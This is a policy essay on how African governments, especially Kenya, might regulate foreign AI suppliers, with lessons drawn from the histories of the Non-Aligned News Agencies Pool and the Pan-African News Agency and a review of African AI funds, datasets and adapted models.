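Whoever audits a model also needs staff who can check what the developer submits. South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, calling it a "work-in-progress" (UCT Libraries, *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2026). Journalists found that it cited nonexistent academic work, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it later that month. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) attributes the citations to officials' use of language models in drafting.

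The direct harm was mostly delay, since the draft was not binding and the department had called it a point of departure. But officials who missed invented references in their own document would have difficulty finding them in a foreign company's long risk assessment, which may also have been written with AI.

### A local legal presence

A local presence rule requires a foreign company to register in the country or name a representative there, so that courts can summon someone. Since August 2025 the European Union has required foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Kenya's bill has no such clause. The draft policy would require foreign companies to comply even if they have no physical presence in the country, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya targets OpenAI, Meta in foreign AI models control plan*.

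Kenyan courts have accepted jurisdiction over a foreign company that has no local office. When content moderators who had worked for a contractor sued Meta in Nairobi, Meta argued that it neither resided nor traded in Kenya. The employment court rejected the argument in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. The moderators could still collect any award more easily if Meta had a local company with a bank account.

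Nigeria obtained a promise of local presence from Twitter by suspending the service. The government imposed the suspension in June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. It lifted the suspension seven months later, announcing that Twitter had agreed to register a Nigerian company and appoint a representative. The ECOWAS court later ruled the suspension unlawful.

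The requirement to have a local representative fails with developers who earn little in a country, because leaving is cheaper than opening an office. It can also help governments censor. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their app stores on the first day of a parliamentary election, after the authorities threatened to prosecute their local staff. A government that wanted a chatbot to stop discussing an election could threaten a local representative in the same way. A rule that let courts serve documents on the representative, but did not make that person criminally liable for what the model writes, would give claimants most of the benefit with much less risk of such pressure.

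Companies with a local presence also leave for their own reasons. The Nairobi site Techweez reported in October 2026 that Microsoft was closing its Africa Development Centre there.

### Reach beyond the border

Extraterritorial rules apply to a company wherever it is. Kenya's draft policy would cover foreign providers if people in Kenya procure, deploy, access or rely on their systems, if someone uses the systems' outputs in Kenya, or if those outputs have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. According to Khusoko, the policy would cover cloud providers, model developers and data-labelling firms, among others. New systems would have to comply once regulations were in force, while existing ones would have two years to complete a risk assessment, or three if they were high-risk.

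The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies if someone in the EU uses their systems' output, so the Kenyan draft is less unusual than it looks. Issaias and Khaoma say the draft lacks a test of whether the company meant to serve Kenyans. EU data protection law has such a test, and applies to foreign businesses mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

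The omission would matter most for small developers. If a student in Hanoi released a translation model for anyone to download and a shopkeeper in Kisumu used it for product descriptions, the student would become a foreign provider under the Kenyan draft, even without knowing about the shopkeeper. The drafters could avoid this by covering only providers that charge Kenyan customers, advertise in Kenya or have many users there.

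It is also unclear how the policy would apply to ordinary chatbots. According to Khusoko, personal, non-commercial use of AI tools would fall outside it. That clearly exempts the user, and it might also free OpenAI from any duty towards someone who uses ChatGPT at home. However, Mwanaspoti names OpenAI as one of the companies the ministry wants to cover.

Enforcement is the larger weakness, even for rich countries. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, 20 million euros. Clearview had no office in the EU, denied that European law applied to it, and did not pay. Courts generally don't collect fines imposed by foreign regulators.

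The 1982 prior consent rule placed the duty on the sending state, so it needed that state's agreement. Kenya's draft improves on this by placing the duty on the company, so no foreign government has to sign. But the company will comply only if it has something to lose in Kenya, as Star had in China.

To reduce the cost of complying, the ministry has proposed that Kenya could recognise companies' compliance with substantially equivalent foreign regimes. Kenyans would then benefit from European testing without paying to repeat it. A 1989 EU directive took a similar approach to cross-border television, allowing a channel that complied with one member state's law to broadcast to all of them, subject to common minimum rules. Kenya's minister for ICT would decide which foreign regimes qualified, under criteria that nobody has yet written. Publishing those criteria and limiting them to the content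 of the foreign rules would make it harder for the minister to grant recognition as a favour.

### Data localisation

Issaias and Khaoma describe a draft policy that would localise only some data. Sensitive and strategic datasets would have to stay in Kenya unless they left under controls, and "critical" systems would need domestic hosting. Lower-risk work could run on ordinary commercial clouds. The bill would only let the minister make regulations on localisation.

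Ogada reports that the draft would also require AI platforms to ensure that Kenyan law governs data generated in Kenya. This differs from requiring the data to stay in Kenya, since a contract can subject data stored in Frankfurt to Kenyan law.

Kenya has had a modest data localisation rule since 2021. Regulations under the Data Protection Act apply to personal data used for certain state purposes, such as elections, the population register and public health systems. Anyone who processes this data must do so in a data centre in Kenya or keep at least one copy there.

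The second option does little about AI. A public hospital could store a copy of every patient's notes in Nairobi and still send the originals to a model in Virginia. A law requiring the hospital to process the notes in Kenya would stop this, but it would also rule out every closed model whose owner does not run it there. The hospital would then need an openly released model on local machines and staff to maintain it. That may be worth the trouble for HIV records but probably not for a leaflet about handwashing, so the tiers in the draft policy are sensible if officials keep the "critical" tier small.

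Strict rules can also hurt other African countries. In 2017 Rwanda's regulator fined the local arm of the South African phone company MTN about 8.5 million dollars for running its computer systems from a hub in Uganda. The African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade, which African leaders adopted in February 2024, is meant to prevent some of this. It generally bars members from requiring businesses from other member states to put computing facilities on their own territory, with exceptions for public policy and security.

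Local storage also helps the local police, which is useful in fraud investigations but dangerous for critics of the government. Kenyan police have arrested people over pictures of the president. If chatbot conversations were stored in Nairobi, the police could search them for people who had considered making such a picture but never did.

### Source code

The African Union's Peace and Security Council favoured source code disclosure, among other policies, in paragraph 10 of its April 2026 communiqué, but the free trade area's digital protocol limits such demands. A member state may not require the transfer of source code, or access to it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by a person or company from another member state. The protocol makes an exception for legitimate public interest reasons, and a separate annex sets the criteria for them.

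But the protocol protects only owners from member states. A Kenyan ministry would need a public interest reason to ask a Ghanaian company for its code, but the protocol would not stop it from asking OpenAI. The protocol therefore restricts the Council's policy mainly where the software is African. Demands on the large foreign suppliers depend on other trade agreements and on the suppliers' willingness to comply. The protocol takes effect only after 22 states have ratified it.

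In 2014, China's banking regulator issued broad rules that would have required technology suppliers to file their source code before selling to Chinese banks. China had to suspend the rules the next year after American companies and officials protested, even though its market is far larger than any African country's.

Source code would also reveal little about how an AI model behaves. The code that runs a large language model is fairly short, and engineers have published much of it. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, but an examiner who read them would learn almost nothing about how the model answers questions on Kenyan land law. Developers would resist giving up weights even more than code, because anyone who has the weights can copy the model.

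A regulator would learn much more from access for testing. Examiners could put thousands of questions in Swahili, Luo and Kikuyu to the version that Kenyans use, and repeat them after each update. Companies have accepted supervised inspection before. Since 2003, Microsoft has let governments examine the code of Windows under controlled conditions, without handing it over. A developer could refuse testers too, but would find that harder to justify, since testing takes only some of its computing time.

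### Government purchasing

Procurement conditions apply only to companies that want public money, so the government can enforce them by refusing to buy from those that don't comply. Kenya's bill would require ministries and counties to comply with the whole Act when they use AI, and the commissioner would review their risk assessments (Parliament of Kenya). The draft policy adds a public registry of public-sector AI systems, according to Techpoint Africa, and explicitly covers public-sector suppliers.

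Kenya's existing purchasing rules partly work against its aim of autonomy. According to Bowmans' summary, public bodies are to prioritise cloud services under the Cloud Policy of 2025 when they buy hardware and software or renew licences. Moloto cites an estimate that foreign vendors provide 80 to 90 per cent of Africa's cloud services. Unless Kenya builds the sovereign cloud promised in the draft policy, the Cloud Policy will mostly send public money and data to foreign companies.

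A purchasing contract can still secure terms that a general law cannot. The ministry of health could require test results in the languages its patients speak, a ban on training with their data, and a year's notice before the supplier retires a model. A supplier that broke these terms would lose the contract, and the ministry would not have to sue it in a foreign court.

This fails when the buyer is too small to matter to the seller, though several ministries or countries could buy together. It also does not cover services the government does not buy. A company may offer a school its chatbot for free, a donor may pay for a clinic's software, and an official can paste a confidential memo into a free chatbot.

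### Blocking Grok

A government blocks a service by ordering internet providers to stop connecting users to it. The providers hold national licences and usually obey, so the government does not need the foreign company's cooperation.

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026, and judged their reply inadequate because it relied mainly on users to report abuse. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day.

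Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after twelve days, and Indonesia on 1 February, after about three weeks. Both governments cited safeguards that X had promised or introduced, and Indonesia restored access on the condition that X kept to them. In mid-January X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes in places where that was illegal.

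It is uncertain how much of this the blocks achieved. British regulators and California's attorney general had opened investigations in the same weeks, and X would have had to respond to them anyway. The blocks probably sped up X's dealings with Indonesia and Malaysia, since the company gave both governments the assurances they wanted. The two countries together have more than 300 million people, and a country of five million that imposed the same block might have waited much longer for an answer.

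Users could still reach Grok during the blocks through a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. The blocks also cut off the ordinary chatbot for people who had never used Grok to undress anyone in an image. Under the three-part test, the aim was plainly legitimate. A ban on the image tool alone would have been milder, but only xAI could switch off that tool separately. Malaysia's case is stronger than Indonesia's because its regulator had formally asked the company to act first. Both cases would have been stronger if a judge had reviewed the orders.

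Italy had shown in 2023 that a block can lead to lasting changes. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by shutting off ChatGPT in Italy. Four weeks later the company restored the service with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The authority had published its demands, so everyone could see when the company had complied.

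### A lending app in Nairobi

Many Kenyans will use foreign models through local products, where the rules apply to several parties. For example, a Nairobi start-up might sell an app to savings groups. The app would read a market trader's mobile-money history, recommend whether the group should lend to her, and explain the recommendation in Swahili. It would send her records to a closed model that an American company runs in the United States.

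In *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, the law firm CMS finds no regulator for AI, but lists the Consumer Protection Act and the Data Protection Act as relevant existing law. The Data Protection Act gives the trader a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects her and is based solely on automated processing. The decision is a human one if the group's members discuss the recommendation and vote, but probably not if they always follow the app.

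| Rule | Start-up | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act, in force | Must have a legal basis for sending her records abroad, and safeguards | Mainly bound through its contract with the start-up |
| AI bill, rejected in committee | Full duties for high-risk systems, as finance is a listed sector | Unclear, because its model is a part of somebody else's product |
| Draft policy, not binding | Covered | Covered, because a group in Kenya uses the output |
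| Domestic hosting, if officials class lending as critical | Must switch to a model that runs in Kenya | Loses the customer or installs the model in Kenya |
| Demand for source code | Can give the app's code but not the model's | Can refuse |
| Block on the developer's chatbot website | Probably unaffected, as the app connects to a different address | Loses Kenyan visitors to the site |

The bill would be hardest on the start-up, which would count as a provider because it sells a system under its own name. It would have to keep records of the training datasets, but the American developer that trained the model will not show it that data, so it could not comply. The savings group might count as a deployer because it uses the app professionally, and would then have to do its own human rights impact assessment before making even a small loan.

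The bill's drafters also mistakenly defined "user" to include anyone an AI system affects. Users must provide safeguards when automated decisions significantly affect a person, so a literal reading would require a trader applying for a loan to help provide safeguards for the decision on her own application.

Issaias and Khaoma report that later legislation under the draft policy would divide liability among developers, deployers, operators, vendors and users. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this division by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give the businesses that build on them documentation of what the models can and cannot do. Kenya could put duties about the model on the American company and duties about lending on the start-up, which alone knows how its customers use the app. If the American company ignored its duties, the start-up should not be liable in its place.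 Kenya could let the start-up rely on documentation from a developer that already complies with a recognised foreign regime.

### Suppliers who withhold their models

Most of these tools work only if the supplier wants to operate in the country. Developers decide where to offer their services, and they have also written rules that apply across borders. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, barred companies with more than half their ownership in countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A Kenyan business with a Chinese majority owner would be shut out even though Anthropic serves Kenya. The Kenyan government would have no say in the decision and no one to appeal to.

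Suppliers may also withdraw because of the conditions themselves. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-interpreting models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and excluded EU residents and companies in the licence. The EU is fairly rich and has about 450 million people, so suppliers would probably withdraw more readily from a single African country that added conditions.

A country's companies can lose access to foreign services because of decisions made abroad. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the company. India had not joined the sanctions, and Nayara had paid for the services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Nayara was a large company with good lawyers, and it was dealing with a supplier that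 had offices in India. That is a reason to want foreign suppliers to have a local legal presence.

In the satellite television dispute, governments argued over whether a sender needed permission to broadcast into another country. Nobody drafted a duty to send television to a country that wanted it, and the free flow doctrine does not oblige anyone to supply information. The UN's principles on satellite surveys are a more useful precedent for access to foreign AI models, because they gave surveyed states access to the data without discrimination and at reasonable cost.

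An equivalent for AI would guarantee customers the same terms in Kenya as in France, and notice before a developer withdrew a model. No African government can impose that on every supplier, but public buyers can write it into their contracts, along with a right to export their data in a format that a competing model can use. A regulator could also make a published notice period a condition of registration for large suppliers. Businesses such as the lending start-up can also protect themselves by testing a second model before they need it, ideally one they have downloaded.

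## Building African news agencies and African AI

A country can try to make the product itself instead of setting conditions for a foreign supplier. Developing countries tried this with two news services, the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool and the Pan-African News Agency, and neither survived the 1990s in its original form. African governments, companies and universities are now trying it with computing centres, language recordings and AI models. The biggest plan is a $60 billion fund that existed mostly on paper at the start of 2026.

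### A pool run from Belgrade

The Pool was an exchange between national news agencies and had no reporters of its own. Each agency chose items from its own news and sent them to Tanjug, the Yugoslav agency, which added them to the news it already transmitted to radio printers abroad. Members did not charge one another, and Yugoslavia paid much of the cost. Later, several agencies were to share the relaying by region and language.

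Slaček Brlek's *The Creation of the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool* uses Yugoslav archives to examine who wanted the Pool and why. Tanjug, the Yugoslav news agency, was ambitious but short of money. In 1970 it had only two permanent correspondents in Africa, in Cairo and Nairobi. Exchanging news with other agencies was a cheap way to cover the rest of the continent. Tanjug had already given radio printers to agencies from Ghana to Bolivia, on condition that they use them to receive its news and forward a copy to the Yugoslav embassy. The foreign ministry liked the arrangement because it spread Yugoslav views. Diplomats also tried to hide how much of the work was theirs, since other members might have suspected Yugoslavia of seeking leadership. When a meeting of Arab and African agencies endorsed the Pool in 1975, the embassy in Tunis was pleased that the text mentioned neither Tanjug nor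 Yugoslavia.

The Pool's first transmission, on 20 January 1975, was a statement by the prime minister of Sri Lanka. A statement by President Tito of Yugoslavia followed the next day, then one by another leader each day. Newspapers wanted little of this. Yugoslav embassies reported reluctance in Libya and Egypt, though papers in Ghana and one in Mexico used the copy well. Officials in Belgrade complained that even the Yugoslav press was slow to print it, and tried to change that through state and party channels.

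The Press Trust of India was also reluctant to take part, so the Indian government submitted news items through its embassy in Belgrade and pressed the agency to join. In 1976 India took the chair of the Pool's coordinating committee while Indira Gandhi's government was censoring the press, which permanently damaged the Pool's reputation among Indian journalists.

The Pool grew from eleven agencies at its launch to 103 agencies and government information services in 1992. Its members exchanged about 8,000 words a day in 1975, 40,000 in 1983 and 120,000 in 1992. But Tanjug alone had put out 85,000 words a day in 1964, and the big four Western agencies put out 33 million a day in 1978. A few countries supplied most of the Pool's items. Slaček Brlek concludes that newspapers in member countries did not use these items widely and that Western newspapers hardly used them.

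The Pool's weakest point was editing. A member government could take a critical item as an insult, and nobody could report a quarrel between two members without causing a diplomatic incident. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, both countries' agencies used the Pool for propaganda, so a newspaper in Lusaka needed Reuters to find out who was winning.

The Pool stopped operating in the mid-1990s, after Yugoslavia broke up. It had helped lower the price of sending news, train journalists and set up agencies in countries that had none. Its members probably benefited more from this help than from the news the Pool carried.

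### The Pan-African News Agency

African information ministers founded the Pan-African News Agency (PANA) in Addis Ababa in July 1979, and it sent its first dispatch on 25 May 1983. *Pan-African News Agency (PANA)*, a page by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO), lists a headquarters in Dakar, Senegal, and regional offices in Khartoum, Lusaka, Kinshasa, Lagos and Tripoli. PANA was meant to link the national agencies, which would send copy to the regional offices for distribution across the continent. Unlike the Pool, it had a staff and a budget. An intergovernmental council of 21 states governed it, and African states provided all its money.

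The Pan-African News Agency's fifth anniversary fell on 25 May 1988. That same week, the foreign ministers of the Organization of African Unity (1988), the African Union's predecessor, passed a resolution on the agency's "financial crisis" and urged members to pay their contributions and arrears. The next year, the organization's *Resolution on Financial Difficulties Confronting the Specialized Agencies* (1989) blamed non-payment for serious trouble at its other agencies as well.

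In February 1993 UNESCO sent a journalist, Babacar Fall, to Dakar to prepare PANA for privatisation. Case reported in the American trade magazine Editor & Publisher that Fall found four correspondents and an administrative payroll of 120,000 dollars a month, and compared the agency to an army with "a lot of generals without troops". PANA produced about 2,000 words a day, carried no news on some days, and reached two of its 49 affiliated countries. Its telephones, fax and telex had been cut off, and Fall spent the first day getting them reconnected.

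The rescue worked for a while. Within about three years, PANA had 41 correspondents and was sending more than 40,000 words a day to 38 countries, on half the old budget. It offered free samples to black-owned newspapers in the United States, such as the *Chicago Defender*, and Fall said they were using the service fully. Daily Post's *PANA To Go Private* gives slightly different figures for the old agency, including eight countries reached instead of two. It also reports that African governments owed PANA 31 million dollars and that PANA itself owed 4.1 million.

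The privatisation plan allotted a quarter of the shares to African news agencies and the rest to newspapers, radio stations and other African companies. In October 1997 PANA went into liquidation and became a company, Panapress. The account of what followed comes mainly from a statement by its striking employees, published by SenePlus as *PANAPRESS DANS L’AGONIE*. They say that around 2000 UNESCO and several states, above all Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, gave the company enough money to secure it for at least ten years, but that it was in crisis again after three. It closed its photographic service in 2018 and stopped paying wages in December 2020. The strikers blame the management and describe the text service as almost dead. They are a party to the dispute, but their reports of unpaid wages and empty offices would be difficult to invent.

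### The West's counter-offer

Western governments preferred paying for equipment and training to negotiating over the duties of the press. UNESCO's *Rapport intérimaire du Directeur général* traces the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC) to a proposal by the American delegation at the 1978 General Conference. Members set up the programme in Belgrade in 1980. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The IPDC* (1983), a hostile paper from a conservative American think tank, the West saw it as a way "to buy peace" by increasing aid to developing countries if they stopped attacking the Western press through UNESCO.

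The Americans were paying for the programme as a substitute for the new information order, but African governments saw it as a first step towards that order. In *CM/Res.896 (XXXVII)*, a June 1981 resolution of the Organization of African Unity, their ministers welcomed the programme as "a decisive step towards" the new order.

The two sides also disagreed about who would control the money. The programme's 35-member council decided how to spend contributions to the common fund, the Special Account, and a majority could outvote the donors. The United States kept its money out of the account so that it could choose the recipients. It had contributed 450,000 dollars by March 1983. M'Bow objected that aid given directly by one country to another served the donor's concerns more than the recipient's wishes. In December 1982 the Soviet Union, Iraq, Cuba and East Germany tried to exclude such aid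 from the programme. They failed, but such aid would get no official credit. Both complaints had some merit, though little money was at stake.

| Measure | US dollars |
|---|---|
| What Mustapha Masmoudi said the programme needed to start | 250 million |
| What he wanted industrialised countries to spend eventually | 15 to 20 billion |
| Pledged to the Special Account by 31 July 1982 | About 3.4 million |
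| Actually paid by that date | About 1.2 million |
| Programme budget for 1982 | 910,000 |

Masmoudi's figures, which the Heritage Foundation reported disapprovingly, were one advocate's estimate, not a total of project applications. The figures for pledges and payments come from UNESCO's report to the United Nations. Members had paid about a third of what they had pledged, and the pledges came to a little over 1 per cent of what Masmoudi thought necessary for a start.

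By early 1983 the programme had divided 1.6 million dollars among 33 projects, an average of less than 50,000 dollars each. PANA got 125,000 dollars to train staff and plan its regional centres. West Germany and an Arab Gulf fund paid separately for the national agencies that would supply it with news. The Heritage Foundation complained that the Special Account had funded only one free-enterprise project, a 15,000 dollar study of whether the kenaf plant could be made into paper pulp. It also pointed out that a private broadcaster had to apply through a national body that was usually part of the government or linked to it. This criticism was fair, and UNESCO did not address it until 1992.

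More money could have paid for lines, printers and training, though it would not have made the news credible. Western governments had said since 1976 that practical help was the right answer to complaints about news, but their own programme provided very little of it.

### Why the news agencies faded

Poor telecommunications explain the slow start better than the end. In 1973 Yugoslav officials judged conditions for cooperation between the agencies "minimal", and Tanjug's signal did not reach central and southern Africa reliably. But PANA increased its output twentyfold in about three years once it had working telephones and reporters. When Panapress ran out of money again in 2003, the internet had already made sending text almost free.

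Unpaid dues did most of the damage to PANA between 1988 and 1993. Governments were not paying for much else either, so the arrears do not show that they were rejecting PANA's news as propaganda. The title of a 1991 resolution in a United Nations document refers to the "precarious financial position" of PANA, the Pan-African Postal Union and the Pan-African Telecommunications Union. Many of these governments were in the middle of a debt crisis, and regional bodies could not force them to pay.

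State ownership hurt both PANA and the Pool by making editors distrust them. Case reports that news outlets regarded PANA as a propaganda tool. There was no obvious private alternative when the two services started, because newspapers and stations in many poor countries earned too little to support an agency. Slaček Brlek makes this point against Western critics who accepted the BBC but not Radio Tanzania. State money does not have to ruin an agency. The French state is AFP's largest customer, but AFP's editors have had some legal protection from political control since 1957. PANA and the Pool had no comparable protection, and they answered to dozens of governments, each of which could object to a story.

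Privatisation removed that problem but exposed PANA's need for customers, which donors could not supply even though they could pay to restart the agency. Fall told Case that a news service is unprofitable "anywhere in the world" and needs another source of income. For Reuters, that was financial data. PANA sensibly planned to follow Reuters by selling information about African companies to businesses abroad, but the strikers' account of the years since suggests that it never earned enough.

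### The 60 billion dollar fund

Ministers and officials from 52 African countries signed a declaration on AI in Kigali on 4 April 2025, together with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital policy. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text. The signatories committed to providing computing infrastructure for every region of the continent, a framework for open African datasets and models, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They also wrote that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money, but did not say who would establish it or when.

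Nine months later the fund still existed largely on paper, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no binding formula for contributions, no public timetable, and no agreed split between governments, development banks and investors. A Senegalese official had said in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit, and that summit ended without a plan for running the fund. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful because someone had at least estimated the cost.

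If the 52 governments shared the 60 billion equally, each would owe more than a billion dollars, more than the smallest collect in taxes in a year. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Contributions would have to vary with wealth, as African Union dues do. Previous governments of these countries fell 31 million dollars behind on their contributions to a news agency. The African Union has since adopted a 0.2 per cent levy on imports to fund itself, but only some members collect it.

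The Kigali signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council of experts from government, companies, civil society and universities, a better mix than PANA's council of states. Smart Africa's steering committee, which the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union chair jointly, was to lead it. Officials were supposed to announce the members first before the Kigali summit and then in July 2025. News Ghana found that the council's structure and authority were still unclear in January 2026. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched another group, the AI Leaders Collective, to turn the continent's AI priorities "into results", according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

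Meanwhile, other funds have multiplied. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were moving a $10 billion initiative into implementation, starting with five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). Three weeks later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund*, 2026). The East African Community has committed its members to a regional fund. These schemes may partly compete for the same donors, and adding up their totals would count some hoped-for money more than once.

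National plans are smaller and easier to check. Morocco plans a $256 million fund for start-ups, which is meant to develop AI at home instead of importing it (Whitehead 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*). In South Africa, the president supports a fund of about $6 million that local entrepreneurs want to set up (Whitehead 2026, *Ramaphosa Backs Planned R100m AI Startup Fund After Silicon Valley Visit*).

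| Project | Announced, in US dollars | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | 60 billion | No formula or timetable in January 2026 |
| Adesina's fund | 10 billion, within a wider 50 billion | Proposal, November 2026 |
| African Development Bank and UN Development Programme | 10 billion | Starting in five countries, October 2026 |
| Cassava computing centres | Up to 720 million | Staged plan, running to about 2029 |
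| Moroccan start-up fund | 256 million | Planned, November 2026 |
| African Next Voices speech recordings | 2.2 million | Recorded and released |

African start-ups raised a little over 200 million dollars in AI-related funding in the two years to January 2026, according to News Ghana. The Kigali figure is about 300 times as large.

### Chips, recordings and models

Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in March 2025 that it would build what it called Africa's first "AI factory", a data centre full of Nvidia chips. It planned to install 3,000 chips in South Africa by the middle of that year and 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over the following three or four years, for up to 720 million dollars. On that timetable, most of the chips would not yet be installed at the end of 2026. Uganda is planning a centre that its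 backers also describe as Africa's first AI factory.

A local data centre shortens the distance data travels and brings the data under local law. It also lets a university rent chips nearby, perhaps in its own currency. But Cassava's shareholders include Google and the American government's development finance agency, which bought in at the end of 2024, and the chips are Nvidia's. Renting from Cassava instead of Amazon therefore reduces a Nairobi hospital's dependence on foreigners but does not end it.

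Speech recordings are much cheaper. The Gates Foundation gave 2.2 million dollars to African Next Voices, in which teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours of people speaking 18 African languages, including Kikuyu, Hausa and isiZulu. Volunteers in Rwanda had earlier recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda for Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech. Google paid for another collection, WAXAL, and left ownership with African partners such as Makerere University in Uganda. Developers need such recordings to make software that recognizes speech, which is especially important for people who have difficulty reading.

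The cheap way to build a model for African languages is to adapt an open-weight one. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 to make Sunflower, which covers 31 languages spoken in Uganda. Sunbird reported in 2025 that Sunflower understood most of them better than any other model. Nigeria's government backed N-ATLaS, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Jacaranda Health, which advises pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya by text message, adapted an earlier Llama model to Swahili. The South African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM from scratch, so it isn't based on a foreign model, but it has only about 0.4 billion weights, against 8 billion in the version of Llama that Nigeria used.

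Private investors seem to have reached a similar conclusion about where to invest. Enza Capital, a Nairobi firm, launched an AI fund in November 2026 but will not back frontier models, the most capable and expensive kind (Whitehead 2026, *Enza Capital Launches Dedicated AI Africa Fund*). In eighteen months, Atlantica Ventures led or co-led investments in four AI infrastructure companies, none of which builds models (Whitehead 2026, *Atlantica Ventures Has Backed Four African AI Infrastructure Startups in 18 Months*).

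### Who owns it, who prefers it, who pays

The news agencies' troubles started with government ownership. Editors distrusted PANA because governments controlled what it carried, and a government chatbot would probably meet the same distrust. If N-ATLaS gave no answer about a corruption case, Nigerians would assume that a minister had ordered this, even if none had. A state can reduce the suspicion by paying for data and models that anybody may inspect and change, and by letting others build the applications. A Nigerian newspaper that disliked N-ATLaS's answers could download the model and retrain it, but editors had no way to change how Samachar produced its reports.

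Foreign ownership is a smaller worry for some adapted models than for others. Alibaba released Qwen 3 under a standard licence that lets people use and sell what they build on it, while Meta attaches its own conditions to Llama. Open recordings create the opposite problem, because foreign companies can use them to improve the closed products they sell to Africans. Lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Pretoria have drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which has easier terms for users in Africa and other developing countries and benefit-sharing terms for everyone else. Courts have yet to establish how well it works against a company that trains on the data without disclosing it.

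The Pool showed that an official launch does little to make people prefer a product. Yugoslavia could not get its own newspapers to use the Pool's copy willingly. A ministry can order its staff to use a national model, but it will struggle to stop them from opening ChatGPT on their phones. "Africa-first" procurement would give African products the steady customers that PANA never had, but it could also protect bad products unless buyers first test them against foreign models in the languages their citizens speak.

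African developers have the best chance with languages that foreign companies have the least reason to work on, such as Lugbara and Ateso. Large companies will keep improving their Swahili and Hausa, which have tens of millions of speakers, so an adapted model's lead in those languages may last only until the next release. The Pool, by contrast, gave editors speeches by heads of state, which they could get anywhere, instead of reports that no other agency had.

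The computing centres will be the hardest projects to keep funded in their fifth year. Owners usually write off AI chips over five or six years, so a centre that opens with donated or subsidised equipment will need new chips at about the age when PANA's members had stopped paying. It also needs constant electricity, in countries where the supply is often short. Cassava is a company, so it has to find customers to cover these costs or close. A government centre could keep paying its staff for years without customers or output, as PANA did.

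Datasets stay useful much longer than news. PANA had to pay its reporters every month, and its news was stale by the next morning. Somebody who records 500 hours of Dholuo pays once, and the recordings will still be useful in ten years because the language changes slowly. If the Gates Foundation stops funding this work, no new recordings will be made, but the old ones can still be downloaded. Adapted models fall in between, since they become outdated as better models appear, but anyone who has kept the data can adapt a newer one, usually for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing time.

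The strongest argument that AI sovereignty is within Africa's reach is that useful tools do not require models that match the world's best. A country can build a health line in its own languages, or a tool that explains court forms, with good recordings, a capable open model, and a few machines, owned or rented. The computing for GPT-4 alone cost about 35 times as much as the African Next Voices project.

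African companies will still buy the best closed models from abroad for harder work, such as writing software. Much of the money to pay the people who collect, correct and test the data has so far come from foreign foundations and companies, but African treasuries could afford it. Africa has roughly 2,000 languages, and at the African Next Voices rate, collecting data for all of them would cost about 250 million dollars, less than half of 1 per cent of the proposed fund. The real cost would be higher, because many of these languages have few speakers in places that are difficult to reach. Masmoudi also wanted 250 million dollars to start the communication programme in 1982, and he got about 1.2 million.

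## Outside pressure on African AI rules

The countries and companies that supply most of Africa's AI have a stake in how African governments regulate it. Supplier governments can threaten African exports, and companies can fund AI policy and help write it. A powerful state can leave the organisation where others are discussing rules, as the United States left UNESCO in 1984. Trade threats and company money played little part in the UNESCO dispute because a declaration about the media did not affect anyone's sales, whereas several current AI proposals would reduce sales.

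### Trade preferences

South Africa has been trying to reform its copyright law since 2015. Its bill would let people copy protected works without permission when the use is fair, a rule its drafters took from American law. It would also help blind readers, who have long lacked books in formats they can use. According to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened to revoke $2.38 billion in trade preferences over the fair use rule. That sum appears to be the value of the exports that entered the United States duty-free, and the duty saved on them would have been much smaller.

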